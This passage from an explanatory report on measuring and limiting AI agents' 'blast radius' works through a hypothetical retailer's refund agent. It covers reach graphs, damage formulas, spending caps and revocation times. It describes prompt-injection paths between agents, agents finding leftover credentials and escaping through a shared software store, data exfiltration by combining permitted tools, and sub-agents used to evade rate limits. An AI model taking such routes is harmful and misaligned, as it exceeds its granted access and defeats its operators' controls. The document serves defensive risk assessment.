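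NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet all ten principles. It has not yet published its practice guide, which will include worked examples built in a laboratory from commercial products. The project's title now uses the term "SI agent" because NIST refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order in September.

### What banks record

A case study in the Financial Stability Board's June draft describes how banks inventory their AI. Some large international banks keep one central inventory for all their AI systems, in software built for the purpose. It records what each system is for, how serious its risks are, who is responsible for it, what it depends on and which approvals it has. The software can also track approvals automatically and show which models depend on each other. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets.

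For agents, banks also record identifiers, the tools each agent can use, its components and its guardrails. Some banks reuse one agent for several purposes, so they record its permitted uses and known risks once, for the agent itself. The more advanced of these banks "certify" an agent by reviewing it, approving it for use within stated boundaries, and recording the approval and the boundaries. A team that wants to use a certified agent can then check whether its purpose falls within those boundaries.

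The Financial Stability Board doesn't name these banks or say how many there are, and it expects the contents of such inventories to change as practice develops. The details it lists for agents, especially the tools, are useful for estimating harm, but they don't include credentials or expiry dates, which staff would need to stop an agent quickly. An inventory based only on that list would show that the refund agent can issue refunds, but might not show that nine other agents use the same key.

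### Keeping the inventory current

The refund agent's record was correct when someone checked it on 2 November, but it will be wrong if the retailer adds the photograph sub-agent on 9 November. It would also become wrong if Hartley changed jobs or an engineer gave the agent a tool for issuing vouchers. The change might even come from a supplier, which can add an agent to a product in a routine update.

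An annual review would miss most of this. The retailer can instead compare the inventory with its systems every night and send the owner any difference, such as a new permission or a service account with no record. Software can read cloud accounts and authorisation grants automatically, but someone may still have to check laptops and outside suppliers.

The retailer can also connect the inventory to the system that issues credentials, so that an agent without a record can't get any. If every credential lapses after 90 days unless the owner renews it, an agent that loses its owner will eventually stop without anyone having to intervene. Booth and colleagues suggest the SCIM standard as a possible way to create, update and remove agents' identities across many systems, so that staff wouldn't have to close each account by hand.

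Both measures have drawbacks. A useful agent may stop working on a Saturday because its owner forgot to renew its credential. If registering an agent takes three weeks, the buyer in the clothing department will probably give her agent her own password instead.

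## What can each agent reach through its tools?

The refund agent can get the whole customer database deleted. Joan Hartley could reasonably miss this if she read only the agent's record, which lists three tools (issue refund, read customer record and send email), none of which changes the database. An agent's reach also depends on the permissions behind its credentials, the systems it can contact over the network, and what those systems and other agents will do at its request.

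### Why a list of tools isn't enough

The software around an agent gives the model a list of tools with a short description of each, and the model picks from it. This list may be incomplete when a task begins. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list every tool available to it in one session. The agent counted 143 tools, but only 43 were visible at the start, and it had to search for the rest.

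The credential behind a tool may permit much more than the tool's description suggests. Suppose a refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, but the payment key behind it also works for payouts to new bank accounts. The agent can't make those payouts as long as only the tool's software holds the key. If the agent finds a copy of the key in a file, the tool no longer limits what the agent can do with it.

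An estimate of maximum harm has to count every permission an agent holds, including those it doesn't use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, though some of the other 99% may be there for emergencies. Agents also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. The same paper cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

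The network determines which systems the agent's computer can contact. If that computer can't connect to the payroll system, a stolen payroll password is useless there. Zentera's *AI Agent Blast Radius* argues for measuring these connections separately from permissions, because a mistake in one doesn't remove the protection the other provides. Zentera sells network isolation, but the argument is sound, and the company concedes that a stolen key still works from any other computer that has a connection.

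Finally, an agent may be able to act through the systems it contacts. For example, the accounts agent could change wages by editing the spreadsheet that the payroll program used to set them.

### Drawing the reach graph

Staff can put all of this into one diagram, a reach graph. They draw a point for every identity, tool, data store and agent, and an arrow from one point to another wherever the first can read, change or instruct the second. They then mark everything the refund agent's arrows lead to, then everything those points lead to, and continue until a round adds nothing new. The agent can potentially reach everything they have marked.

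They also need to label the arrows by type of access, because some types extend an agent's reach more than others. An agent that can instruct a second agent may be able to do everything the second agent can. If it can change a file, it can influence every program that acts on that file. Reading usually gives an agent no further access unless it reads a credential. It then gains all the access of the credential's identity, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they found keys left by earlier agents.

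To find what each agent can reach, Zentera suggests checking network connections, tools, services that several projects share, other agents, and credentials that also work elsewhere. It says that shared services such as ticketing systems, chat platforms and software stores fail its test in most first assessments, though it gives no figures. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a shared software store.

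A reach graph is useful even if nobody can predict what an agent will do. If an agent really has no path to a database, it can't delete the database, whatever the model outputs. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that no checker can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will break a rule. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a certain program and delete everything if the program ever finishes. A perfect checker would have to determine whether the program finishes, and mathematicians proved long ago that no method can do this for all programs.

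The graph also shows what a useful tool inventory should contain. For the refund agent, it would look like this:

| Tool | Intended use | What the credential permits | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | Refund the order under discussion | Any refund or payout | Customers' accounts; any bank account if the agent obtains the key |
| Read customer record | Look up the customer in the chat | Reading every customer's record | All customers' names, addresses and orders |
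| Send email | Confirm a refund | Sending to any address | Anyone outside the company; any program inside it that acts on emails |

### Two harmless tools can combine

Someone approving an agent's tools one at a time might not object to a tool that reads customer records or to one that sends email. The agent can do little harm by reading records if it can't pass them on, and its emails can't leak customers' details if it has none. An agent with both tools can send any customer's details to anyone.

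*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes an agent that reads sensitive data, compresses it so that it is no longer recognisable, and sends it out with a general network tool. The agent has permission for every step. A filter that searches outgoing emails for names and addresses wouldn't reliably prevent this.

Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. Three tools make three pairs, but the 143 tools in Takashita's session make 10,153. It is quicker to label each tool by its effects, such as reading private data or sending something outside the company, and look for dangerous combinations of effects. Takashita used ten classes of effect, which make 45 pairs.

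Risk assessments often miss the risks from combining components because they rate each one separately. In *Response to Consultation*, a personal submission to the Financial Stability Board, Ramasamy S warns that a chain of low-risk components can produce a high-risk action. He recommends assessing what the whole system can do from beginning to end.

The retailer can keep both tools if it restricts them. The software behind them could take the customer's identity from her login, fetch only her record and send email only to her address. The model would then be unable to choose whose record it reads or who receives the email. The agent would still have everything it needs for refunds.

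### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, which lets a customer use the refund agent's permissions through the agent, is much older than AI agents. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company that rented out computer time.

Users could name a file in which the compiler should save extra output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for his output, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

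Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them separate. His solution was for the user to give the compiler a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use the user's capability for the user's output and its own for the statistics. The user had no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't have given the compiler one.

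David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they process instructions and data as the same stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never eliminate it. They should therefore assume that, at worst, an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow.

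He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This works well for an agent that summarises emails from strangers, but it is harder to apply to the refund agent because its job is to do something customers can't do themselves. The retailer would need an ordinary program between the agent and the payment company to check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that she hasn't already been refunded.

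Tools can be confused deputies too. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined publicly available servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and found a widespread problem of servers reusing one caller's authorisation without checking who was making the next request.

### The refund agent's hidden path

The retailer's finance department has a reporting agent. Staff email it questions, such as how many kettles customers returned in October, and it looks up the answer in the customer database. It accepts requests from any company address. The engineer who built it was in a hurry and gave it a database administrator's credential, so it can change and delete records as well as read them.

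The refund agent also sends its emails from a company address. A customer could therefore try to persuade it to email the reporting agent an instruction to delete the customer database. If both agents complied, every system involved would receive a valid request from an identity with the right permissions.

The same path could cause an accident. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to close her account. The agent has no tool for that, so it emails the reporting agent, which writes a faulty database command and deletes everyone's account.

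The retailer wouldn't find this path by reading either agent's record. The refund agent's record correctly lists no sub-agents, because the refund agent doesn't start the reporting agent. The reporting agent's record shows the administrator's credential, but lists only finance staff as allowed to give it instructions. The path appears when someone draws both agents on one graph and asks what else can email the reporting agent.

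The Hacker News (2025) reports a similar weakness in Now Assist, an AI product from the business software company ServiceNow. Under the default settings, its agents could find and recruit each other, which an attacker could exploit to copy company data, change records and gain further privileges. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, the security company that found the problem, said this was expected behaviour under those settings, not a bug. In its own account, AppOmni says the attack worked even with protection features switched on, and recommends supervising agents and keeping their duties separate.

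The retailer's best remedy is to give the reporting agent a read-only database credential. That removes the path to deletion for everyone who can email the agent, including people and programs the retailer hasn't thought of. Narrowing the refund agent's email tool would close the path only for that agent.

A general rule would also prevent such paths. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that an agent's reach can't grow through delegation if every agent can pass on only part of its own authority. The proof also covers a damage budget that shrinks as the agents act. Each agent has no more resources in its scope and no more budget left than the agent that delegated to it, so anything it can harm was already within the earlier agent's limits.

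The refund agent's path doesn't meet the condition for this proof, because the reporting agent acts on the refund agent's request but uses its own, much wider credential. Ramasamy S similarly recommends that sub-agents inherit their parent's limits. This is sensible but wouldn't help here, because the reporting agent isn't a sub-agent.

### How far declarations differ from what tools can do

The most detailed measurement concerns agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a new task. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. An AI model read every file in each skill and recorded what the skill appeared able to do. The researchers then ran all but three in a sandbox and recorded what happened.

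A skill's author can declare which tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so. The researchers compared these declarations with what the model had found:

| Result | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Only left something out | 300 | 39% |
| Only listed something the skill showed no sign of using | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

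In total, 59% of the declarations understated what the skill could do. They most often omitted running system commands and sending data over the network, both of which can considerably extend an agent's reach. The format has no way to declare access to credentials, though 13% of all the skills appeared to have it. Even an accurate declaration doesn't restrict what a skill can do. In at least one major agent, its only effect is to let the agent use the listed tools without asking the user first.

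Pandey and colleagues also found 628 skills that combined private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out, the same combination that makes the refund agent dangerous. Four in five of the skills with the two highest levels of exposure had passed the check for malice.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. If the AI model attributed abilities to skills that didn't have them, the 59% is too high. For example, about half of the skills appeared able to run system commands, but only one in twelve was seen doing so in the sandbox. A single run uses only some of a skill's code, though, so the true share could still be close to half.

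Auditing a tool server by reading its code can give very different results from auditing it by running it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested an auditing program on nine tool servers that had been made vulnerable on purpose. The program flagged only the two Python servers when it read the code, because it can't analyse JavaScript code, but it flagged all nine when it ran them. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, despite having different flaws, so the program may have picked up something they had in common. The test included no safe servers, so it can't show how often the program raises false alarms.

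Ordinary software also has excess permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions developers gave cloud applications with those the applications needed, and found that 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions they could use to gain further privileges. An agent that can instruct one of these applications may be able to use those permissions too.

### What the map misses

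Some paths are never written down. Takashita tested software that traces such paths automatically, using a trading program in which the AI component must never place an order. An older safety test had searched one file for forbidden names, but one of those names, "place_order", didn't exist anywhere in the program. The functions that placed orders had other names. The tracing software caught all eight forbidden paths that Takashita planted, while the older test caught two.

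That test was small, and the person who ran it wrote both the program and the tracing software. When Takashita tried the software on a second program, it initially found only three of the 11 entry points that led to something dangerous, because it couldn't follow two common ways of writing a call. An arrow may be missing from a reach graph because no path exists or because the software missed it, so staff should also test the boundaries by trying to cross them.

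General-purpose tools are difficult to map because nobody can list everything they can do. A code interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes, and a browser can do anything a website allows its logged-in user to do. In the coding agent's session, Takashita considered what would happen if someone removed every tool with a given effect except the command line, which runs system commands. Five of the ten classes of effect were still possible, including changing files and using the network. The other five, such as publishing or sending messages, needed credentials that the command line didn't have. For such tools, staff should map everything the computer can contact and every credential on it, and treat all of it as within the agent's reach.

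Tools also change after someone has drawn the map. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers agents more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and almost all the programs that connect agents to such servers switch on new tools automatically. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of skills that relied on other software didn't fix the version of at least one component, so an update could change what the skill does. The retailer can reduce this risk by fixing the versions and keeping new tools switched off until someone adds them to the map.

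Software flaws are the hardest to allow for, because a flaw creates a path that nobody designed. A map of OpenAI's test as its engineers intended it would have shown the agents reaching no further than the software store. The retailer can draw a second map that assumes the agent controls every system it can contact, so the refund agent could do everything those systems' credentials permit. The second map will include many paths that don't exist today, but it shows which single failure would extend the agent's reach the most.

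## How is the maximum harm calculated?

A reach graph shows what the refund agent could damage, but not how much. For an action the agent can repeat, such as a refund, the retailer needs four numbers: how many times a minute the agent can act, the most that one action can cost, the stop time in minutes, and any hard limit on the total. The loss can't exceed the first three multiplied together, and it can't exceed the hard limit, so the maximum is whichever amount is smaller. In symbols:

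H ≤ min(C, r × v × t)

H is the harm, C the hard limit, r the number of actions per minute, v the largest loss from one action and t the stop time.

Each number has to be the largest possible one, not a typical one. If the agent usually makes three refunds a minute but the payment company would accept 200, r is 200. The rate also has to cover every copy of the agent, because the agent may be chatting with dozens of customers at once. A limit that resets counts once for each period in which the fault is active, so the accounts agent's £5,000 daily cap gave a maximum of £15,000. Where there is no hard limit, the account balance or the number of records in the database serves as the limit, as long as nobody adds money or records.

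The formula fails for a single irreversible action, such as the deletion at PocketOS, because multiplying by a stop time of nearly zero gives a loss of nearly zero. For such an action, H is v, the value of whatever the agent can destroy, so only measures taken in advance can reduce it.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, reach a similar result with a different method in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share they would lose and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability that an agent does something harmful, the severity of the harm and the blast radius. Severity falls by the share of the harm that the firm can both detect and repair. If the firm detects 80% of the harm and can repair half of that, severity falls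 by 40%. If it can repair nothing, detection doesn't reduce severity.

The paper also proves that no amount of spending on detection or repair can bring irreversible harm within a firm's limit. The proof assumes that human review can't intercept the harmful action. That holds for a reviewer who reads the logs afterwards, but not for an approval trigger that the payment system enforces, so such a trigger can count as prevention.

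### The refund agent's figures

Suppose the refund tool rejects any refund above £500, the payment company accepts 200 requests a minute, and it takes 12 minutes from the first bad refund to cancel the payment key. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Case | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds with no cap | 200 a minute × £500 × 12 minutes | £1,200,000 |
| Refunds with a £50,000 daily cap | The smaller of £50,000 and £1,200,000 | £50,000 |
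| Ten agents with separate £50,000 caps on one payment account | 10 × £50,000 | £500,000 |
| Customer records read | 1,000 a minute × 12 minutes | 12,000 records |
| Customer database, while the path through the reporting agent exists | One command | All of it |

At £100,000 a minute, the agent would use up the daily cap in 30 seconds. Once the cap is in place, cutting the stop time from 12 minutes to six saves no money. The retailer should check when the cap resets. If it resets at midnight and the fault begins at 11.55 pm, the agent can use it up twice and lose £100,000. A cap on the total in any 24-hour period avoids this.

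The refund agent shares its payment key with nine other agents, so a cap on that key would cover all ten. If each agent had its own key and cap, all ten would still draw on the same account, which could then lose £500,000 in a day.

This requires all ten agents to fail together, which a faulty update could cause if they run on the same model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring a combined ceiling for agents that share a model supplier or a system for carrying out their actions. The retailer could keep the separate caps and add an £80,000 cap for the whole account. A combined cap of £50,000 would reduce the maximum loss further, but one faulty agent could use all of it and leave the other nine unable to pay legitimate refunds.

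The cap on refunds does not limit how many customer records the agent can expose. Cutting the stop time to six minutes would halve that number. Limiting how many emails the agent can send would help much less, since one email can carry thousands of records. A limit on reading, such as 500 records in any hour, would reduce the maximum from 12,000 to 500.

The database calculation needs no multiplication, because the reporting agent could damage all of the database until the retailer makes the agent's credential read-only. Even then, the retailer should check whether the agent can email its answers outside the company. If it can, someone might use it to send out every customer's record, and the figure of 12,000 would be far too low.

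### Which limit reduces which number?

Organisations usually put several limits around an agent, one inside another. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a sandbox around the agent's program, then restrictions on files, on network connections, on the rate of requests and on spending. If the agent escapes from an inner layer, the outer ones can still limit the damage. Each layer mainly affects one part of the calculation:

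| Limit | What it reduces | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and restricted files | Data and credentials within reach | It can't open the file that holds the payment key |
| Network rules | Systems within reach | It can contact only the payment company, the customer database and the mail server |
| Rate limit | r | The payment company accepts 20 requests a minute instead of 200 |
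| Cap on each action | v | The tool rejects refunds above £500 |
| Budget | C | The payment company stops paying after £50,000 in a day |
| Approval trigger | r, for the actions it covers | Refunds above £200 wait for a clerk |
| Automatic expiry | t, if nobody notices the fault | The agent's credentials lapse after an hour |

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) also matches each control to a quantity, but describes the match as a tendency, because one control can affect several quantities. For example, the approval trigger in the table also reduces v for refunds that nobody checks, from £500 to £200. With this trigger but no daily cap, the agent could lose £480,000 in 12 minutes, plus any refunds the clerk approved by mistake.

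An agent that can start sub-agents can use them to get around some of these limits. If each sub-agent may send 20 requests a minute, 50 of them can send 1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the platform running the agents cap the number of sub-agents that can exist at once, their requests, and their use of resources. It also recommends a fixed lifespan for each agent, so that one left running after its parent stops will eventually shut itself down.

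A cap on each action is easy to set, but it doesn't limit the total, as the accounts agent's £999 payments showed. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) compared this kind of cap with a budget in a simulated customer service desk. The five cases included a routine return, a refund flagged as possible fraud and a request to delete an account. Each risky action needed an amount reserved from the budget before it could go ahead. If too little remained, the software turned the action into a draft or passed it to a person.

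With no limits, the average loss was $302. A cap on each action reduced it only to $287 and allowed about 75% of what the agent tried to do, weighted by importance. A budget of 700 units allowed a similar share, 77%, but reduced the loss to $147. A budget of 100 units reduced the loss to $13 but allowed only 20%. A budget of 1,000 units allowed everything, and the loss was the same as with no limits.

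Chen counted wrongly refused requests as losses, since a limit that blocked every refund would otherwise have looked perfect. The simulation is still weak evidence of how much a real retailer would save, because Chen wrote the five cases and chose the losses. It does show how a cap on each action can fail to prevent most of the loss.

A second test shows why a budget is a poor defence against irreversible actions. Chen recorded 360 runs in which three models proposed changes to a database, then replayed them under different budgets. With budgets of up to 6,250 units, no run deleted a table, and the average loss was at most $227. Deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,500 units, 53% of the runs made a destructive change, and the average loss rose to $947. An organisation that never wants an agent to delete a table should forbid the deletion outright.

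Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions in a similar way, by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software blocks the forbidden actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. If the retailer pays £45,000 in legitimate refunds on its busiest day in January, a £50,000 cap is just high enough, but a £20,000 cap would block refunds that customers are owed. The retailer could set a lower cap for most of the year and let Joan Hartley, the agent's owner, ask the payment company to raise it for January, which would also raise the maximum harm.

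### A radius that can't grow through delegation

*Bounded Agents* defines an agent's maximal blast radius as a set of resources, not a sum of money. A resource is in the set if the agent has permission to use it and its risk score is no higher than what remains of the agent's damage budget. With simplified symbols, the definition is:

M = {x in S : b(x) ≤ B − U}

S is the set of resources the agent may use, b(x) is the score of resource x, B is the budget ceiling and U is the amount already used. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the organisation sets them before the agent starts work. By default, 40% of a score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage would be to undo, and 20% how sensitive the data is. The paper's examples include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an email outside the company and 0.88 for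 a live database.

Suppose the refund agent has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used 0.1. It has 0.8 left, enough to read a customer record or send an email, but not to access the database. It then starts the sub-agent that examines photographs. By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, which is 0.63 here, and the 0.1 already used counts against it. That leaves the sub-agent 0.53, which is not enough to read a customer record.

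These rules imply that the radius can't grow. A sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role, its ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and its used budget is no lower. Every resource in its set is therefore also in the parent's set, and the same holds at every later step in the chain.

The proof assumes that software outside the model narrows each scope and keeps count of the budget, that every agent in the chain uses the same scores, and that no attacker can take over that software or forge its records. It also covers only a single chain. If the refund agent starts ten photograph agents side by side, none of them can exceed its parent's limits alone, but together they might, unless they draw on a shared count. The budget also resets with each session, so a fraudster who opened 50 chats might get 50 budgets.

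*Bounded Agents* reports tests on 99 delegation scenarios with up to eight steps and on public collections of simulated attacks, but it has no data from real deployments. All 99 scenarios gave the expected result. In one collection of attacks, the controls blocked all 544 attempts to steal data by combining permitted actions. But 60% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action and the agent had permission to take it. A false £500 refund would be one such attack. In another test, with a simulated person giving approvals, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points.

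### Direct and effective radius

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) measures how far apart an agent's powers lie within an organisation. The organisation's systems form a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments, teams and individual resources. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest branch that contains both. It is 1/2 if they share only the company, 1/8 if they share a division, 1/32 if they share a department and 1/128 if they share a team. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources.

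An agent's direct radius is the greatest distance between any two actions it can take itself. Its effective radius also includes the actions of agents it can influence by exchanging messages with them or writing something they read. The influence can pass through several agents, but Parisel ignores any link below a threshold the organisation sets.

In Parisel's worked example, a finance agent can write to an interest-rate feed and to a task queue in the same department. Its direct radius is about 0.055. Another agent reads that queue and has access to an engineering key for signing software. The finance agent's effective radius is therefore about 0.219, roughly four times its direct radius, although nobody has given it new permissions.

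The refund agent resembles this finance agent because it reaches the database only by emailing the reporting agent. Comparing the two radii could prompt someone to examine that path. But the measure ignores what an agent does to a resource, so it counts reading a database the same as deleting it. The best remedy is for the retailer to make the reporting agent's credential read-only, but doing so wouldn't change the refund agent's effective radius.

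Parisel assumes that the organisation has drawn the tree correctly and labelled its sensitive parts. The theory also assumes that two agents able to message each other can each influence the other. If they only share a resource, the agent that writes to it can influence the agent that reads it, but not the reverse. The theory counts everything an influenced agent can do, even if that agent would refuse the request. These assumptions tend to overstate reach, which is reasonable for a first check. The theory leaves out time, delays in revocation and financial loss. Parisel tested it only on the invented example.

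Neither theory produces a figure that a board could compare with a loss of £50,000. Parisel's radius is more useful for deciding which agents to examine first, and the *Bounded Agents* method is a way to stop limits from growing as agents delegate. The retailer would still need the formula to calculate the amounts.

### Are the figures good enough to use?

Some inputs to a maximum are guesses, but fewer than people tend to expect. The £500 limit is a rule in the refund tool, and the payment company can confirm the daily cap. The cost of a leaked record is a guess, so that answer should stay as 12,000 records and not be converted to money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between dollars, exposed records and rule breaches, and that choosing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. Their own measure is the set of all combinations of controls that would keep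 each kind of harm within its own limit.

Calculations that use probabilities need more guesswork. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* gives a formula for the most attempts an agent can be allowed while keeping the chance of losing control below a chosen level. The formula takes the risks at each attempt as inputs and assumes they don't change with the number of attempts allowed, so the paper describes the result as conditional on the model and "not a guarantee".

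Commercial tools can make guesses look like measurements. In PlainID's *Agent Blast-Radius Simulator*, users answer questions about an agent's access and get results such as a score of 54 out of 100 and a "breach exposure" of $3,192,000. The simulator calculates the dollar figure by taking an average from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches and scaling it by the likelihood of a leak, the score and the sensitivity of the data. The actual loss could be many times larger, because the figure is an average adjusted for likelihood rather than a maximum. PlainID describes the figure as directional and says the tool isn't an audit, but it offers a "board-ready" report that includes it. The company also sells the four guardrails that reduce the score when the user switches them on.

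A single score can also hide a disaster in one area behind good marks in another. Julka (2026), in *From Model Validation to Agentic Assurance*, argues that good marks elsewhere should never offset some failures, such as unrestricted access to customers' money or an emergency stop that doesn't work. By this standard, the refund agent's path to the database should rule out a good overall score, however well the retailer had capped its refunds.

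Harm to outsiders is harder to deal with, because it may have no natural cap. Trading losses can also be uncapped, even when they fall on the agent's owner. Someone who sells an option on shares without owning them promises to supply them later at a fixed price. If the market price rises, the seller has to buy them at whatever they then cost. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that let AI agents trade options and found that 13 could reach a loss with no upper limit. Seventeen of the 26 could trade without a person's approval. Two brokers' products required the customer to approve every order, but the customer could still approve a ruinous one.

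For these trades, v has no maximum, so a short stop time doesn't cap the loss. Stopping the agent leaves the position open, and the loss can keep growing. The maximum harm is unlimited unless the broker blocks all uncovered sales.

The same applies to much of the harm an agent can do to other people. Chen puts actions that bind a third party, such as sending an email or filing a legal document, in a separate class and passes them to a person by default, because no budget can pay for reversing an obligation to somebody else. The method doesn't price privacy losses. The retailer can count the customers whose details leak, but it can't calculate the most harm a stranger might do with their addresses, so it can only reduce the number of addresses the agent can send.

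The most serious objection is that the maximum is valid only if containment works. *Bounded Loops* (2026) presents proofs that an agent's spending will stay within a limit. After completing the proofs, the researchers found a defect in how their own software enforced the limit, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. They found it by asking, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" The retailer can ask whoever tests its daily cap the same question, because tests that would still pass with the cap switched off don't show that it works.

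The retailer can also calculate how much it could lose if each limit fails. If the payment company's cap works, the refund agent can lose up to £50,000. If the cap fails, it can lose up to £1.2 million. If the agent also obtains the payment key, it can bypass the refund tool and its £500 limit. It could then empty the account in one payout, losing £3 million if that is the balance. The gap between £50,000 and £3 million shows how much the retailer depends on the cap and on keeping the key away from the agent.

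These figures may all be wrong, but they can be tested. A tester can try to make a refund of £501, or send requests in a test account until the payment company refuses them. The retailer can time how long cancelling the key takes. A single day's loss of £60,000 would prove that the £50,000 maximum was wrong, and the retailer would have a short list of assumptions to check. An expected loss is much harder to disprove, because one bad year doesn't show that an estimate of the average is wrong.

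## How quickly can an agent be stopped, and by whom?

The 12 minutes in the refund agent's calculation came from a plan that nobody had tried. The plan allowed eight minutes to detect a fault, three to decide what to do and one to revoke the agent's access. Suppose the retailer has since replaced the payment key that ten agents shared with a separate token for each agent, which lasts an hour and renews itself. It then runs a drill, using a test account at the payment company. (The drill and its figures are invented too.)

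Detecting the problem and deciding to stop the agent both go as planned. An engineer disables the agent's service account, but test refunds keep going through for another 60 minutes. The disabled account can't get a new token, but the payment company accepts the last one until it expires. The company checked the old key every time an agent used it, so cancelling that key would have stopped the refunds immediately. The new tokens show which agent made a refund, but stopping an agent takes longer with them.

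| | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Revocation | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Stop time | 12 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Most it could refund without a cap | £1.2 million | £7.1 million |
| Most it could refund with the £50,000 cap | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Most customer records it could read | 12,000 | 71,000 |

The agent could lose the full £7.1 million only if its account refilled automatically, because a balance of £3 million would run out in half an hour. With the cap, the longer stop time makes no difference to refunds. Nothing similar protects the customer records, and the agent's token for reading them also lasts an hour. Even a limit of 500 records in any hour would let the agent read 1,000, because it could reach the limit twice before the token expired.

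### What delays detection

The retailer's monitoring software adds up refunds every five minutes, and an alert can take three more to reach someone, which gives the plan's figure of eight minutes. That figure applies only to faults large enough to set off the alert. Suppose honest customers claim £30,000 on an ordinary day, leaving £20,000 of the daily cap. A fraudster could take the rest with 40 false refunds of £500, one every 36 minutes, without setting off the alert. If the finance department compares refunds with returned goods only once a month, the fraudster could take £600,000 before anyone noticed. Comparing them daily would limit this loss far more than a faster alert would.

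Some harm sets off no alert, as when an OpenAI agent opened Medicare's files and the company took weeks to find out. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests watching which tools and data an agent uses. An agent may be exceeding its task if it queries databases it doesn't need or opens more customer records than the job requires. The refund agent should open only one customer's record in each chat, so a simple program can raise an alert when it opens a second. A coding agent is much harder to watch this way, because almost any file might be relevant to its work.

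### Who can decide to stop it?

The plan allows three minutes for a decision, on the assumption that someone with authority is on duty. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the alert might reach a security analyst who has never heard of Joan Hartley and isn't allowed to stop refunds. She would spend the first half hour looking for someone who can. Even if she has the authority, she may hesitate, because she would get the blame if the alarm were false and customers went without their refunds that Sunday.

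The retailer can settle this in advance by letting anyone on the duty rota stop the agent without asking, while only Hartley can restart it. It should also promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm. A needless stop delays refunds by a few hours, but leaving a faulty agent running could cost £100,000 a minute if the cap has failed.

Software can also make the decision. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* draws several lessons from Knight's 2012 trading loss, including that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For example, the payment company could have software suspend the refund agent after 20 refunds in one minute. A fault that issued refunds that quickly would be stopped within a minute, even if nobody was awake. However, the same rule might stop the agent on the morning after Christmas, when thousands of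 customers want to return presents.

Other companies can also stop the agent. The payment company can refuse its requests, the cloud provider can shut down the servers it runs on, and the model supplier can cut off its access. These companies will seldom act first, because they don't know what the retailer's normal refunds look like. The retailer should still find out whom to call at each company and how long each takes to respond on weekends.

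### Telling an agent to stop, ending its process and revoking its access

People use "kill switch" for several different actions, most of which leave something running:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop | Possibly nothing, because the model may not follow the message | Everything |
| Ending its process | One running copy of the agent | Other copies, sub-agents and queued jobs |
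| Disabling its account | New logins and new tokens | Requests with tokens it already has |
| Revoking its tokens and sessions | All further requests that use them | Queued jobs, and requests with keys the agent has made or found |
| Cancelling queued jobs | Refunds and emails that haven't gone out | Anything that still has working access |

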